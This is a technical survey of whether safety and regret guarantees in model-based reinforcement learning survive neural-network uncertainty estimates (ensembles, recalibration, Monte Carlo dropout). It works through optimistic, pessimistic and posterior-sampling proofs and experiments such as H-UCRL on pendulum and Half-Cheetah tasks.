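# Whether confidence-bound safety guarantees survive neural network approximations of uncertainty

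## What the guarantees require of an uncertainty estimate

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The agent starts out knowing little about its environment, so some of the actions it tries will waste reward or do harm. For some agents, researchers have proved theorems that limit this damage. One kind bounds the reward the agent gives up while it learns. Another guarantees that, with high probability, the agent stays within a safety limit throughout training.

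Both kinds of guarantee assume either that the agent's error bars contain the truth or that the agent holds an exact Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to every possible environment given a prior belief and the data so far. In a toy world with a few dozen states, the agent can get valid error bars by counting. A robot with cameras and seven joints has too many states for this, so its designers use neural networks and estimate uncertainty from a quantity that is easier to compute, often the disagreement among about five networks. This substitution does not ensure that the new error bars contain the truth. How much of a guarantee remains depends on which property of the error bars its proof uses.

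### What the agent does not know

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, a reward arrives, and the environment moves to a new state

s′ = f(s, a) + noise.

The function f is fixed but unknown to the agent. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Most of the theorems use the episodic version, in which the agent follows one policy for a set number of steps, the environment resets, and the agent picks a new policy using what it observed.

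Noise and ignorance of f both keep the agent from predicting s′. The noise remains however long the agent watches. Ignorance of f is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can in principle reduce (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*). Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin. After many flips, half of them heads, the belief about the coin's bias concentrates near 0.5, but the outcomes vary as much as before. An agent that explores wherever outcomes vary would never stop flipping the coin.

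Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where it is collected. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a problem in which every training example sits at input 0, where the labels are coin flips, while the label at input 1 equals a hidden bit. A million more examples at input 0 would reveal nothing about the bit, but a single example at input 1 would reveal it. A cautious agent is often in this position because it collects data only in the region it has already certified as safe.

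### The calibrated-model condition

After t episodes the agent's learned model supplies a prediction μₜ(s, a) of the next state and a spread σₜ(s, a), which is the model's own estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. A confidence multiplier βₜ turns the spread into an interval. The confidence set Mₜ collects every function that stays inside the interval everywhere:

Mₜ = { g : |g(s, a) − μₜ(s, a)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(s, a) for all s and a }.

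The calibrated-model condition is that the true f belongs to all of these sets. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μₜ(s, a)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(s, a) for all states s, all actions a and all times t at once.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) used this condition to prove safety, and *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) used it to bound lost reward. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) still assumes it and warns that, if it fails, there is no proof that the model's epistemic uncertainty guides exploration.

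The failure probability δ covers all states, actions and times at once, so the condition requires uniform coverage. This is a much stronger property than average coverage, which is the share of inputs at which the interval contains the truth. The definition also requires only that a suitable βₜ exist, but the agent has to use a specific value.

For finite sets of states and actions, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a half-width of √(Z/N), where N counts the visits to a given state and action and Z = log(16S²AHK/δ), for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. The logarithm grows with S, A, H and K because the bounds must all hold at once. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Z is about 21, and after 100 visits the half-width is 0.46 on a reward that runs from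 0 to 1. A textbook bound for a single fixed state and action would give 0.14.

The standard tool for continuous states is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose posterior mean and spread have exact formulas. It is defined by a kernel, which sets how strongly the function's values at neighbouring points are correlated. A Gaussian process provably meets the calibrated-model condition if f has a finite norm in the kernel's function space, which roughly means that f is as smooth as the kernel requires. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) assumes that the designer knows a bound on that norm, so even with a Gaussian process the guarantee depends on information that the data do not supply.

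Neural networks produce a spread by other routes:

- An ensemble is several networks with different random starts. Their average is the prediction and their disagreement is the spread. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) rates ensembles among the most robust recipes in practice, at a training cost that grows with the number of members.
- Bootstrapping gives each member its own resampled or perturbed copy of the data, so that the disagreement reflects how much the answer depends on the particular sample.
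- Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a single network, in training and again at prediction time. Each pass, as *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) puts it, amounts to drawing a sub-network, though the resulting spread does not shrink when the same data repeat.
- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of single values. Nobody can compute the exact posterior except for the simplest networks, so practice relies on approximations.

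None of these has a proof that the true value lies inside the interval everywhere. Curi and colleagues state that neural networks are not calibrated in general, and suggest recalibrating them after training.

### Optimism and lost reward

J(g, π) is the reward that policy π would earn in an episode if g were the true model. The regret of episode t is J(f, π⋆) − J(f, πₜ), where f is the real environment, π⋆ is the best policy for it, and πₜ is the policy the agent used. Total regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average regret per episode goes to zero.

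An optimistic agent searches over policies and over the models in its confidence set together. It finds the pair (πₜ, gₜ) with the highest value of J and executes πₜ. Suppose the true f is in the set. Then (f, π⋆) was among the candidates, so J(gₜ, πₜ) ≥ J(f, π⋆), and therefore

J(f, π⋆) − J(f, πₜ) ≤ J(gₜ, πₜ) − J(f, πₜ).

The unknown best policy has dropped out. What remains compares one policy under two models, and since both models lie in the set, their predictions at any state and action differ by at most 2βₜσₜ(s, a). To turn one-step differences into a difference in reward, swap gₜ for f one step at a time along the real trajectory. If moving the next state by one unit changes the optimistic forecast of the remaining reward by at most L, then

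regret of the episode ≤ 2Lβₜ × (expected sum of σₜ(s, a) along the path that πₜ takes in the real environment).

An episode that loses a lot of reward must have passed through states with a large spread, and the agent now has data from those states. If the spread shrinks fast enough where data accumulate, total regret is sublinear.

The proof uses coverage along two paths. The interval has to contain the truth along the path the agent takes, so that the spread accounts for the loss, and along the path of π⋆, so that the agent does not rule out the best policy. Failure on the second path is worse, because an agent that has wrongly ruled out the best policy collects no data along that policy's path and may lose the same amount in every later episode. H-UCRL, the algorithm of Curi and colleagues, carries out the optimistic search with an ensemble instead of a set that provably contains f.

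### Pessimism and the cost limit

Safety theorems add a cost to the reward. Let C(g, π) be the expected cost of an episode under policy π if g were the true model, and let d be the limit. A pessimistic agent permits a policy only if every model in the confidence set keeps it within the limit. If f is one of those models, then

C(f, π) ≤ (largest C(g, π) over all g in Mₜ) ≤ d,

and the proof is over. Because the calibrated-model condition covers all times at once, the limit holds in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts safety in the same form, as a worst case over a well-calibrated model.

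A stricter version forbids bad states instead of capping an expected cost. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, let the model predict a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the real next state and every member of it is safe, the real next state is safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) extends the argument to a whole run by induction. The agent begins with a collection of states known to be safe. To test a new state, it takes the lower confidence bound on the safety of a state already in the collection and subtracts the most that safety could change over the distance between the two. It adds the new state only if the result is above the threshold for at least one state in the collection. As long as every confidence interval contains the true safety value,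 every addition is safe, and an agent that moves only within the collection stays safe.

This proof does not need the spread to shrink. A very wide interval is still safe, but it rules out every policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that early in training there may be no policy that passes the pessimistic test. The agent therefore needs a policy that its designers already know to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume one, and remark that safe learning is in general impossible without further assumptions. In the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, the agent runs the known policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost drops below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass the pessimistic test.

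*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses a rule that starts exploring earlier by choosing at random between the known policy and a new one. Let w be the pessimistic bound on the new policy's cost and b an upper bound on the known policy's cost. When w exceeds the limit d, the agent runs the known policy with probability (w − d)/(w − b). If d = 10, b = 6 and w = 14, this probability is 4/8 = ½, and the expected cost is at most ½ × 6 + ½ × 14 = 10.

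If the intervals are too narrow, w might be 11 when the new policy actually costs 14. The rule would then give the known policy a probability of only 1/5. If the known policy costs 6, the true expected cost is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 14 = 12.4, which breaks the limit even though the agent calculates a cost of exactly 10.

Caution increases regret even when the confidence intervals are valid. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm has regret of order √T/ρ + 1/(mρ) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the margin by which the known policy stays under the limit and ρ is the largest margin any policy could achieve. They also prove that no algorithm that respects the limit in every episode can improve on this dependence on T, m and ρ, so every such algorithm has high regret when the known policy is only barely safe.

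### Posterior sampling and its equality

In posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model g from its posterior at the start of each episode, computes the best policy for g, and follows it. It doesn't need to search for a best or worst model. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gave one of the first regret bounds for an agent that does not use optimism.

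Write V(g) for the best reward achievable in model g. Before the episode, the agent's posterior describes what it knows about f, and g is a draw from that same posterior. Given the data, f and g therefore have the same distribution, and the expected value of V(f) − V(g) is zero. The policy πₜ is optimal for g, so V(g) = J(g, πₜ), and

expected regret = E[V(f) − J(f, πₜ)] = E[J(g, πₜ) − J(f, πₜ)].

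The right-hand side has the same form as under optimism, except that the sampled model replaces the most favourable one, and the same step-by-step comparison bounds it. Confidence sets appear only in the analysis. The sampled model and the true one are equally likely to fall outside a given set, so one coverage bound applies to both.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) closes a long-standing gap in this theory. It proves that posterior sampling has regret of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, in finite problems with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps. This is the best possible rate, and it holds under any prior, including priors that make all parts of the environment statistically dependent. The theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior and exact planning for the sampled model.

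The guarantee holds for any prior, provided the environment is drawn from the same prior that the agent uses, and the expectation averages over such draws. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that there may therefore be hard environments on which the agent learns poorly. Osband, Van Roy and Russo partly answer this by extending their bound to any single environment with non-zero prior probability, but a continuous prior gives each environment probability zero.

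Approximation weakens this argument more than the other two. If the agent draws from some other distribution, V(f) − V(g) no longer averages to zero. If that distribution systematically undervalues the best policies, the average difference is positive in every episode until the distribution improves. An optimistic agent can tolerate intervals that are too wide, though it learns more slowly, but posterior sampling starts from an equality between two distributions, so errors in either direction invalidate that step.

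### Low regret and staying safe

Regret measures reward, so an agent can have low regret and still do harm. Suppose an agent has two actions. The first can be repeated at will and always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The second can be taken only once, and it leads irreversibly to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step forever, with equal probability. Suppose also that the agent's uncertainty estimate is exactly right, assigning a probability of 0.5 to each outcome.

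The optimistic agent takes the second action immediately, because the best model in its set predicts a reward of 1 per step, and half the time it ends up in the bad state permanently. The posterior-sampling agent draws the good model half the time, so it enters the bad state in its first episode with probability ¼. If it doesn't take the second action, it learns nothing about it and has the same chance of drawing the good model in the next episode, so its long-run risk is also one half. The pessimistic agent, with a limit that rules out the bad state, never takes the second action, so it never learns whether that would have been better.

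In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show that no agent can guarantee high reward without further assumptions, using a close relative of this problem that they call "Heaven or Hell". They observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes that every error is recoverable. Episodic resets are one form of that assumption because they treat a permanent loss as one bad episode, which is accurate for a simulator but not for a car.

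*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result about agents whose performance approaches, in every computable environment, the best still achievable from their current position. An agent in a trap can count as optimal by this definition, since the best policy from inside the trap does no better. If the environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, eventually bring about any given event or lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The result covers a posterior-sampling agent with an exact posterior. It may be less relevant to real systems, since few have to take every computable environment seriously and an agent with a narrower prior has less to test. This limitation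 does not affect the two-action example, which contains only two possible worlds.

When the problem includes a cost limit, the optimistic algorithms that Liu and colleagues review have total regret and total constraint violation of order √K over K episodes. The average violation per episode goes to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) adds a cost limit to posterior sampling and obtains bounded, but not zero, violation. To get zero violation in every episode, Liu and colleagues combine pessimism about cost with a known safe policy. Plaut and colleagues replace the known policy with a mentor whom the agent can ask in unfamiliar situations, and they prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time. In both approaches, the initial knowledge of what is safe comes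 from outside the agent.

### Coverage in numbers, and what β can repair

A figure such as "95% coverage" sounds close to a guarantee. Suppose a model's interval contains the truth with probability 0.95 at each of 1,000 points, independently. The probability that all 1,000 intervals hold is

0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³.

If errors are independent, each interval needs coverage of about 99.995% for a 95% chance that all the intervals hold. With Gaussian errors, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 4.05. Assuming independence somewhat overstates the coverage needed, because errors at neighbouring states tend to be correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, 95% coverage for each interval would be enough. Real models lie between these extremes, and the Gaussian process proofs work because the kernel specifies how strongly neighbouring values are correlated.

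Average coverage is also a poor substitute because the agent does not choose policies at random. Suppose a pessimistic agent rates 1,000 candidate policies and its upper bounds on cost hold for 950 of them. Some of the other 50 are dangerous but appear to be within the cost limit. If more dangerous policies tend to bring more reward, as when a robot is rewarded for moving faster, the agent will choose one of those 50 far more often than one time in twenty. Optimization therefore favours policies with errors that a random test sample would mostly miss. Recalibrating on such a sample corrects the average coverage but does not fix this problem.

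Sometimes the error bars are wrong everywhere by the same factor. If the prediction error is Gaussian and the reported spread is three times too small, a nominal two-sigma interval extends only two thirds of a true standard deviation to either side, and it contains the truth about 49.5% of the time instead of 95.4%. Multiplying β by three fully corrects the interval, but the agent has to learn that factor before the guarantee is supposed to start.

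The ratio of error to spread usually varies across states and actions, and β must be as large as the largest ratio. If the error is 0.2 at two points and the spread is 0.1 at one and 0.001 at the other, the second point requires a β of 200, which widens the interval at the first to ±20. With intervals this wide, an optimistic algorithm explores almost at random, and a pessimistic one permits almost nothing beyond the starting policy.

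If the spread is zero and the error is not, no β can make the bound cover the error, because β × 0 = 0. Young's hidden-bit problem produces this case. If the members of an ensemble have all learned the best available prediction, they all answer ½ at input 1. The spread is 0, but the true value is either 0 or 1, so the error is ½. Young proves that disagreement collapses in this way in networks that learn across many tasks to give the best prediction from whatever data they receive. In the experiments, the ensemble's measure of uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed flat. For an ensemble that fits one fixed dataset exactly, which is the case closest to ordinary practice, Young's formula for the spread contains only leftover randomness from the initial weights, scaled by a training setting. This spread can be far above or far below the true uncertainty.

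A designer can set a fixed floor on every spread so that no interval shrinks to zero width. A high enough floor restores coverage, but it also adds a term to the regret bound in every episode. More data does not reduce this term, so its total grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

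## Optimistic planning with a neural ensemble

An optimistic agent has to search for the best combination of a policy and a model from its confidence set. Nobody could carry out this search for a robot with continuous states, so the earlier algorithms with regret proofs for that setting remained theoretical. H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), which Curi and colleagues published in 2020, turns the search into ordinary planning. It works with any model that provides a prediction and an uncertainty estimate, including an ensemble of neural networks.

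### The model error as an extra action

Every model g in the confidence set stays within βσ of the mean prediction μ. It can therefore take the form

g(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a),

where η has one value between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the state. Setting η to 0 everywhere gives the mean prediction, and setting it to 1 gives the upper edge of the interval. Choosing a model is now the same as choosing η. Once the policy fixes the action in each state, η depends only on the state, just as a policy does, so the planner can treat it as a second set of controls.

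Suppose the model predicts that a cart will be at position 2.0 after the next step, with a spread σ of 0.1, and β is 2. The cart could then be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2. In simulation, the planner controls the cart's motor and a free control, η, that shifts the cart by up to 0.2 in either direction. If there is a reward to the right, the planner sets η = 1 and the simulated cart lands at 2.2. On the real cart, the agent executes only the motor command. As data accumulate and σ shrinks, the free control shifts the cart less and the simulation approaches the mean model.

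The planning problem grows because a system with q actions and p state coordinates now has q + p controls. That means 3 instead of 1 for a pendulum and 23 instead of 6 for the simulated running robot Half-Cheetah. But existing planners work unchanged. Curi and colleagues train a policy network on simulated data and refine its actions by short-range planning at every real step.

The planner picks a new η at each simulated step, so the model's intervals need to be valid only for predictions one step ahead. The planner represents η as a smooth function, and Curi and colleagues prove that smooth functions are enough as long as the spread stays above some positive minimum.

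### How β and the horizon enter the regret bound

If the confidence set contains the true dynamics, any optimistic agent's regret in an episode is at most the gap between its policy's simulated and real reward. The rest of the proof bounds how far the simulation differs from the real system.

It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Let L_f, L_π and L_σ be the constants of the dynamics, the policy and the spread. Let dₙ be the distance between the real and the simulated state after n steps with the same noise. Then

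dₙ₊₁ ≤ 2β σ(sₙ) + G dₙ, where G = (L_f + 2βL_σ) √(1 + L_π).

The first term is new disagreement between two models in the same confidence set. The second is disagreement from earlier steps, which grows by a factor G at each step. Part of this growth comes from the real dynamics, which can push nearby states apart. The rest arises because the simulation may have reached a state with a larger spread, where the planner has more freedom to choose a favourable outcome.

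Over an episode of H steps the factor G compounds, and β compounds with it. Curi and colleagues obtain, for T episodes,

total regret ≤ constant × (L_σ β)ᴴ × √(T H³ I_T).

Here I_T is the largest sum of squared spreads that the agent could encounter in T episodes. If the model never learns, I_T grows in proportion to T, so the square root is also proportional to T and the bound is useless.

For a Gaussian process, I_T provably grows more slowly than T. The squared spread at a point measures how much information an observation there would add about f, and the total information available from a smooth kernel grows very slowly, like a power of log T for the common squared-exponential kernel. The multiplier β also grows with the total information, so the regret is of order √T × (log T)^((H+1)/2) when everything except T is fixed. Any fixed power of log T eventually grows more slowly than √T,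 so the average regret per episode goes to zero.

The pendulum task in the experiments has 400 steps per episode, which makes the exponent about 200. Even without the constants, the bound falls permanently below T only after roughly 10¹⁴⁰⁰ episodes. The factor G is also very large, since 1.1 per step compounds to about 3 × 10¹⁶ over 400 steps. Curi and colleagues show that the exponential factor disappears if the agent knows in advance how smooth the dynamics are, but they accept it in exchange for an algorithm that can run in practice. The theorem therefore establishes that H-UCRL with a Gaussian process converges, but it gives no useful limit on the reward lost in an experiment of realistic length.

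For a neural ensemble, the proof lacks both the calibrated-model condition and a bound on I_T. The bound on I_T is missing because no theorem guarantees that the members' disagreement shrinks at a given rate where data accumulate. Calibrating the ensemble would therefore still not prove a bound on its regret.

### The pendulum and the running robot

The experiments test whether optimism helps when the proof does not apply. Curi and colleagues used ensembles of five networks, each predicting a mean and a noise level, and compared three ways of planning. Greedy planning maximizes expected reward, averaged over the model's uncertainty. Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member per episode and plans with it. H-UCRL uses the mean and variance of the whole ensemble and adds the extra controls.

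The main test is a pendulum that starts at the bottom, with a reward only near the upright position and a penalty for each use of the motor. Doing nothing scores zero and a small push scores slightly less, so doing nothing looks best until the agent has discovered the full swing. Without a penalty, all three methods solved the task, because random motion was enough to find the swing. At a penalty of 0.1, greedy planning succeeded only sometimes. At 0.2, only H-UCRL swung the pendulum up, and it did so with both neural ensembles and Gaussian processes.

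H-UCRL's advantage depended on the task. All methods did equally well when a seven-joint robot arm had to reach for a target or push an object, probably because the reward rises smoothly towards the goal. When Curi and colleagues replaced the reaching reward with one that is positive only near the target, H-UCRL did better than the other methods, especially with larger penalties. On Half-Cheetah, it learned faster at every penalty, including zero.

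Curi and colleagues were surprised that Thompson sampling failed, and they tested several explanations on the pendulum. The ensemble members' one-step predictions still differed. Training all members on the same data, without resampling, made little difference. Ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 members each found the swing in one run out of five at a penalty of 0.1, and no ensemble found it at 0.2.

The most informative test used models saved during an H-UCRL run. After the first episode, optimistic planning on the ensemble always found a simulated swing-up, but planning on any single member never did. One member's predictions may be optimistic for the start of the swing and another's for the end. H-UCRL can combine them because it chooses a new point in the interval at every step, whereas Thompson sampling uses one member throughout. Curi and colleagues estimate that if B members vary enough for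 one-step predictions, it would take Bᴴ members to represent H-step trajectories equally well.

They conclude that five members are enough for reasonable one-step intervals. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured reward and not how often the intervals contained the true next state. If the members' predictions differed more in unfamiliar states, the agent would be drawn to explore those states even if the intervals were too narrow or too wide.

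### What recalibration guarantees

Curi and colleagues write that recalibration can make neural networks satisfy the calibrated-model condition, and cite a 2018 method by Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon. Their experiments include no recalibration step.

The method starts from a network that predicts a full probability distribution for the next value of a quantity, such as a joint angle. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to learned dynamics:

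1. Set aside some of the observed transitions and train the model on the rest.
2. For each transition set aside, compute the probability that the model gave to an outcome no larger than the one that occurred. If the model is calibrated, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. For each probability level, count how often the outcome fell below the model's quantile at that level. Fit an increasing curve R that maps the stated level to the observed frequency.
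4. Pass all later predictions through R.

Suppose the outcome falls below the model's 90% quantile only 70% of the time, and below its 99% quantile 90% of the time. Then R maps 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.99 to 0.9, and the recalibrated model uses the old 99% quantile as its new 90% quantile. The agent repeats the procedure as new data arrive.

With enough data, the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies if future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. This average coverage falls short of the calibrated-model condition in several ways.

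First, R is a single curve for all states and actions. Like a single β, it can fully correct only errors that are the same everywhere. If the network is overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, R reflects only the mixture. Malik and colleagues note that a model that assigns the same average probability to every transition can be calibrated but would be useless for planning.

Second, the agent changes its input distribution when it changes policy. It gathers held-out data with old policies, but a new policy may visit other states. Malik and colleagues prove that in a finite problem, a calibrated model gives the correct value of a policy. Their proof averages over the states that the policy visits, so the model must be calibrated on that distribution. The agent has no data from that distribution until it tries the policy.

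Third, uniform coverage requires levels so close to 100% that they are hard to check. The earlier example of 1,000 independent intervals required 99.995%. At that level, 20,000 held-out transitions would contain one failure on average, which is far too few to estimate the curve there.

Another difference is that recalibration targets held-out outcomes, which contain noise, while the calibrated-model condition concerns the noise-free function f. Intervals that fit noisy outcomes will often contain f as well, but they never become narrower than the noise. If the agent used their width as its spread, I_T would grow in proportion to T and the regret bound would again be useless. Recalibrating only the ensemble's disagreement would avoid this, but the agent never observes f without noise, so it has nothing to compare the disagreement with. The problem disappears only in noise-free environments,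 which include many simulators.

Recent measurements also raise doubts about the average guarantee when data are limited. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) applies Kuleshov's method to dropout networks on four datasets. On one of the paper's two measures of calibration error, the method reduced the error from 19.25 to 14.42 on one dataset and from 16.14 to 14.76 on another, but raised it from 3.33 to 5.40 on a third. The change on the fourth was within the noise. The paper's proposed method reduced this error to between 0.26 and 2.74.

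### A planner that finds its model's errors

Planning tends to select overestimated plans even when the model's errors are pure chance. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 2.5 on average.

For example, a robot's held-out data could be 95% walking and 5% running. After recalibration, the model's 95% intervals contain the outcome of every walking transition and of no running transition. Average coverage is exactly 95%, so recalibration makes no further change. Walking earns a reward of 6, and the model predicts 6 ± 1. Running earns 2 because the robot falls, but the model predicts 8 ± 1. The optimistic planner compares an upper bound of 7 for walking with 9 for running, so it chooses running, where coverage is zero.

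This error may be short-lived, because once the robot falls, the fall enters the training data and the model's estimated value of running drops. If falls do no lasting damage, the agent loses a few episodes for each error. But a network can be wrong in many regions, so the planner may then choose another overestimated plan.

The opposite error does more damage. Suppose running would earn 10 and the model predicts 4 ± 1. Its upper bound is 5, so the robot always walks and earns 4 less per episode than it would by running. All new data now come from walking, where the intervals are valid, and measured coverage rises from 95% towards 100%. Because this looks like underconfidence, the next round of recalibration narrows the intervals, including the one for running. The calibration statistics improve, but the robot becomes less likely to try running and correct its estimate.

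Malik and colleagues observed both kinds of error in a simpler setting, where an agent repeatedly sees some features and chooses one of several options. They examined cases where the standard optimistic agent chose wrongly and a recalibrated one chose correctly. The standard agent had underestimated the best option and overestimated the one it picked. Recalibration fixed both errors in these cases, so an average correction can help when the errors have a common pattern.

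### What recalibration gained in practice

That experiment used LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm that assumes reward is a linear function of the features. Recalibration made no difference on two synthetic datasets where that assumption is true, but it helped on real data. Over 2,000 choices, average reward rose from 558 to 678 on a forest-cover dataset, from 131 to 199 on one about adults' incomes, and from 208 to 604 on census data, out of a possible 1,200 each. On a mushroom dataset it rose from 1,429 to 1,676, though with a large margin of error. Even the recalibrated agent stayed far below the optimum, because the linear model still did not fit the data.

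Malik and colleagues also tested neural models. In one task, a dropout network used sales records for 100 products from a supermarket chain in Ecuador to predict demand for an agent that ordered a store's perishable goods. Recalibration cut the sum of wasted and missing units from 20,506 to 16,793, about 18%, although the paper's text gives the gain as 14%. The uncalibrated agent had ordered too little. After recalibration, shortages fell from 5.4% to 2.8% of units shipped, and waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2%.

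For robot control, they added a recalibration layer to an ensemble and retrained the layer on separate data after every trial. On Half-Cheetah, the agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the leading earlier method needed. On two other tasks, it did at least as well as the uncalibrated ensemble.

These gains are substantial for such a small addition, but most of them do not bear directly on the optimistic proof. The inventory and robot agents chose plans by expected reward, so they needed good averages and did not rely on upper bounds. Only the LinUCB agent was optimistic, and its model was linear. None of the experiments tested whether the intervals held at all states and actions simultaneously. Malik and colleagues also note that the recalibrated intervals can be correct but too wide to be useful, and that the method handles each state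 coordinate separately because recalibrating them jointly is computationally intractable.

### How later algorithms justify the assumption

Two optimistic algorithms from 2025 and 2026 keep the calibration assumption in their theory and use ensembles in their experiments. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza et al., 2025) drops H-UCRL's extra controls. Its agent plans with the mean model and adds a bonus λσ(s, a) to the reward at every step. With Gaussian noise, the total regret is of order √T × Γ^(3/2), where Γ measures the information that a Gaussian process can gain from T episodes. This is a large improvement on H-UCRL's bound, where the power of Γ increases with episode length. The method is also practical for larger systems. A simulated humanoid with 67 state coordinates and 21 actions would need 88 controls under H-UCRL but only 21 under SOMBRL.

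The proofs cover Gaussian processes. For neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues state that the guarantees extend to well-calibrated models such as Bayesian neural networks, and they cite Kuleshov's method for the calibration. In most of the experiments, the spread is the disagreement among ensemble members. The bonus weight λ is also set outside the theorem, by an automatic rule that raises it when the current policy chooses actions with less uncertainty than a slowly updated copy of itself does. This rule keeps the agent exploring but does not compare the spread with the actual error.

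The optimistic agent nevertheless solved tasks with rare rewards on which greedy versions failed. With another kind of Bayesian network, it learned to park a radio-controlled car by drifting in 20 attempts. Without the bonus, the same system learned this task in only one run out of five. These results show that a spread with no coverage guarantee can be a useful signal for exploration.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* extends H-UCRL to an environment with an adversary and a safety constraint. Its regret bound again contains β to the power H. The paper justifies the calibration assumption for neural networks by noting that one-step predictions "can be recalibrated", citing Malik and colleagues. The experiments, on a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, use the variability across ensemble members as the spread, and the description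 of the training includes no recalibration. The justification therefore depends on a step that the tested agent does not take, and even with recalibration the agent would have only average coverage.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the Bayesian posterior concentrates on the true dynamics. Their agent earns a bonus for the information it expects to gain about the environment, and they prove that under this assumption the bonus goes to zero as data accumulate. The proof does not require a valid interval at any finite time, but it also does not bound regret. For large problems, they approximate the posterior with an ensemble, which takes less computation, and measure expected information gain by how much the members disagree. The proof does not cover this approximation, because the members' disagreement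 can also vanish while they are all wrong, as in Young's hidden-bit problem.

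## Dropout and Bayesian neural networks in place of the posterior

Unlike ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks are meant to approximate a posterior. This raises the questions of how far the approximation is from the exact posterior, and whether even the exact posterior would satisfy the theorems' conditions.

### How dropout produces a spread

Engineers first used dropout only in training, to keep networks from fitting their data too closely. For each example, dropout randomly switches off each unit with probability r, the dropout rate. Monte Carlo dropout continues this during prediction, so the same input gives a different answer on each pass. If five passes predict that a cart will be at 2.1, 1.9, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, the prediction is their mean, 2.0, and the spread is their standard deviation, about 0.26.

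Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this procedure approximates a Bayesian posterior. Their argument uses variational inference, which turns an intractable application of Bayes' rule into an optimization problem. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions over the network's weights and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimizing it amounts to minimizing

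(expected misfit to the data) + (divergence from the prior).

Gal and Ghahramani chose the family of distributions that dropout generates by removing random units from a network with fixed weights. One random choice of units per example gives an unbiased estimate of the misfit, and the divergence from the prior reduces, approximately, to a penalty on large weights. Their sum is the loss that engineers already minimize when they train with dropout and weight decay, so any network trained this way provides an approximate posterior without any extra training.

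The argument equates dropout with the best member of a family of distributions, but it does not bound how far that member is from the posterior. The family is also odd, because every member gives each unit a large probability of contributing exactly zero.

Gal and Ghahramani tested the spread of dropout predictions on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, predicting values well beyond the last one. An ordinary network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. The dropout average was also implausible, but its spread was large enough to serve as a warning. However, the spread depended on the type of unit. For a network with tanh units, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible.

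### Duplicated data

Osband and colleagues prove that the dropout distribution does not change when the dataset is duplicated. The training loss is an average over examples, so duplicating every example leaves it unchanged. The same weights therefore minimize it, and dropout still switches off units at the same rate. Under Bayes' rule, the copies would count as new evidence and narrow the posterior.

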